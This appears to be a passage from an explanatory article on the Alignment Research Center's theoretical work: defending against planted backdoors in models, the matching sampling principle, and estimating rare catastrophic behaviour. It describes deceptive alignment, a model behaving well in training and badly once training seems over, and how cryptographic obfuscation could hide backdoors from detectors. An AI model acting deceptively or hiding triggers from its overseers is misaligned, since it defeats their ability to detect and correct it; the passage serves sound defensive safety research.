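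At best, a defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability roughly proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can achieve this by learning a replacement from samples of the given function, repeating this many times, and letting the replacements vote on the given input. If the majority disagrees with the given function, the input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each replacement needs about 200,000 samples, and the proof bounds the chance of losing at about 1.5%.

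This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can protect it. They also show that when programs have access to a shared random function, an efficient defender can protect some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. They conjecture that such classes exist whenever one-way functions do.

A much faster defence is known for decision trees, which ask about one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf with the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, that trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and that ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in each of the two trees, and the trees give different answers on every input that reaches both leaves. If the leaves' depths added up to less than 40, more than one input in 2⁴⁰ would reach both, which the rules forbid.

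A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability below 0.1%, since at most one input in 2²⁰ reaches each such leaf. So the trigger almost certainly reaches a leaf shallower than depth 20 in the original tree, and must then reach one at depth 20 or more in the altered tree. The defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches. Christiano and colleagues call defences like this mechanistic, because they look at how the function computed its answer and do not run it on other inputs.

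If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender against backdoors can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits in general. The proof uses a pseudorandom function to make the correct output at the trigger unpredictable, and an obfuscator to hide that the attacker changed it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in a model that no efficient algorithm can detect by examining the finished model alone.

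These theorems concern defenders without advice, so they don't refute the conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A defender who had the attacker's secret key could compute the right answer at the trigger and compare it with the circuit's output. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC applied this to its underlying worry, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. ARC suggested that people who train a model might be able to detect such behaviour even if the finished model is impossible to analyse, because they can observe the whole training process.

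Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the analogy. Nobody chooses a deceptive model's trigger at random, and learning a replacement may reproduce the deception, because learning produced it. They hoped for more mechanistic defences and asked whether an efficient defender exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

Christiano and colleagues presented the paper at the ITCS conference in 2025. By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had largely set aside its more general project of flagging outputs that a model reached by an unusual mechanism. One of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had managed to turn the hope behind that project into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

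### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now asks less of an explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC calls the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle.

In the main version, the network takes a context c and an input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. For every type of network there should be a single estimator. For every setting of the network's weights there should be an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that works for every number of samples m. Given the explanation, the estimator must meet three conditions:

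- Its running time is at most a constant times that of m runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most 1/m times the average variance of the output. This is the expected squared error of m random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

The contexts are there because an explanation for a single average could just state the answer. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator never relies on untried inputs behaving like tried ones. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ. Random sampling would suggest an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ until there is an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1.

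The principle has the same motivation as the no-coincidence conjecture. If a rough argument predicts an average output of 50% and the true average is 49%, a gap too large to be chance, some structure must be responsible. Perhaps only ten input bits matter, and about 49% of their 1,024 settings give 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, because the estimator can try all their settings.

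Unlike V, the estimator does not have to be able to check the claims in an explanation. A training process might try many random networks and keep one whose average is far from typical by luck. An observer of the training could report this but could not prove it briefly, and ARC thinks the estimator should accept the report. By the same reasoning, the explanation for a P-circuit could just be a statement that the circuit has P, so a planted P-circuit does not refute this version, however well its maker has hidden the structure.

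In 2026, ARC stated an average-case version, which requires the estimator to match sampling only on average over random networks of a given type. For reversible circuits, this version hardly involves P, according to a calculation that is not from a published source. Suppose the task is to estimate the share of a random circuit's 2²ⁿ relevant inputs that violate P. An estimator that outputs 2⁻ⁿ for every circuit has an average squared error of about 2⁻³ⁿ, compared with 2⁻ⁿ/m for m samples. It matches sampling until m reaches about 2²ⁿ, by which point there is time to try every input. Its estimate is wrong for every P-circuit, but P-circuits are far too rare to affect the average.

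ARC's "train and explain" version is about finding explanations. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that reads the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor longer than training, and produces an explanation that is good enough on average. ARC expects the explainer to build its explanation as training builds the network. This resembles replay, since the explainer can see everything the maker did.

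The hard-core bit does not refute this version either. Suppose the training algorithm outputs the test D for some t. If it chose x and computed t, the explainer can read x among the random choices. If it chose t directly, the explainer can't find the preimage, but it can do better than sampling by always estimating zero. D fires on one input in 2ⁿ for half of all t, and never for the rest, so the zero estimate has an average squared error of 2⁻²ⁿ/2. An estimate from m samples has an average squared error of about 2⁻ⁿ/(2m), which is larger until m is about 2ⁿ, when there is time to try every x.

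The 2025 post mentions cryptography only in a footnote, but the 2026 post discusses obfuscation directly. It concedes that if somebody could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the training instead and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. The post connects this approach with short descriptions of the process that made a model. For instance, a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to recreate AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play board games without human examples. But that program takes very long to run, so the post suggests adding longer programs that run faster.

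The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far worked mostly on networks with random weights, where no explanation is needed. It reports an estimator that beats sampling on random networks of a standard layered type, and partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. It has also launched a public contest, run with the company AIcrowd, to improve its estimates for random networks.

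### Behaviour too rare for sampling

The error allowance creates a problem for ARC because the behaviour ARC most wants to predict is rare. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on a fraction p of inputs. With m random samples, the expected squared error is about p/m. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/m. With a million samples and a catastrophe on one input in a billion, sampling has an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵, while always answering zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator can therefore satisfy the accuracy condition while ignoring any behaviour too rare for sampling to find, even a catastrophe that would happen about once a day in a system handling a billion requests a day.

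ARC regards matching sampling as only a minimum, and expects an estimator that matches it in every case to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the conditions separately takes about three million samples and gives a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* also describes experiments where methods that use a model's internals did better than plain sampling at estimating rare behaviour.

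These are reasons for optimism about ordinary networks, but the principle does not guarantee that they hold. The saving in the example depends on recognising the three conditions and knowing that they are independent, which an obfuscator could prevent. Even without an obfuscator, the structure can be hard to see. Thomas Read found a logical formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate ever receives an unusual combination. Yet the formula differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input. This trigger becomes obvious once someone finds the right way to rewrite the formula.

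ARC also plans to search for bad inputs. It would train a distribution over inputs to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to avoid them on that distribution. A behaviour that is rare on ordinary inputs could then become common enough to estimate. The footnote on cryptography considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. ARC wants to train this behaviour away without knowing the factors, so it needs a way to describe distributions that nobody can sample from.

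The hard-core bit suggests that this might work even when the explanation is out of reach, although ARC has not made the argument. Nobody can sample from the distribution that contains only the preimage of t, or tell whether D fires there, but a sensible estimator would give a probability of 50%. That is high enough to train against, and the easiest way to lower the estimate is to remove the test. The drawback is a false alarm for the half of all t where D never fires. The argument also depends on somebody thinking to ask about the preimage of t, which is easy when the test is visible but may not be when it is obfuscated.

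Flagging anything unfamiliar would catch some triggers that nobody thought to ask about. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC considered a system that does something disastrous once in a billion or a trillion inputs. If it behaved well on a million training examples, one could flag any internal event that never occurred in them. As long as new inputs come from the same distribution, only about one in a million should cause a false alarm. But inputs change over time. A system trained before 2024 would encounter an unfamiliar date as soon as that year began, and Xu acknowledged that flagging everything new would then flag too much. ARC had mostly put this project on hold by 2026.

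That leaves the plan to watch training, which ARC believes is necessary for estimates that hold up against a model trying to deceive. The plan covers whatever training writes into the weights, including facts that the model learns and people don't know. It assumes that the training data are not designed to deceive, and ARC sets aside concerns about data poisoning in the 2026 post. ARC also has no worked example of turning structure into advice. It says in the post that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case, and that continued failure to produce one would be a huge red flag.
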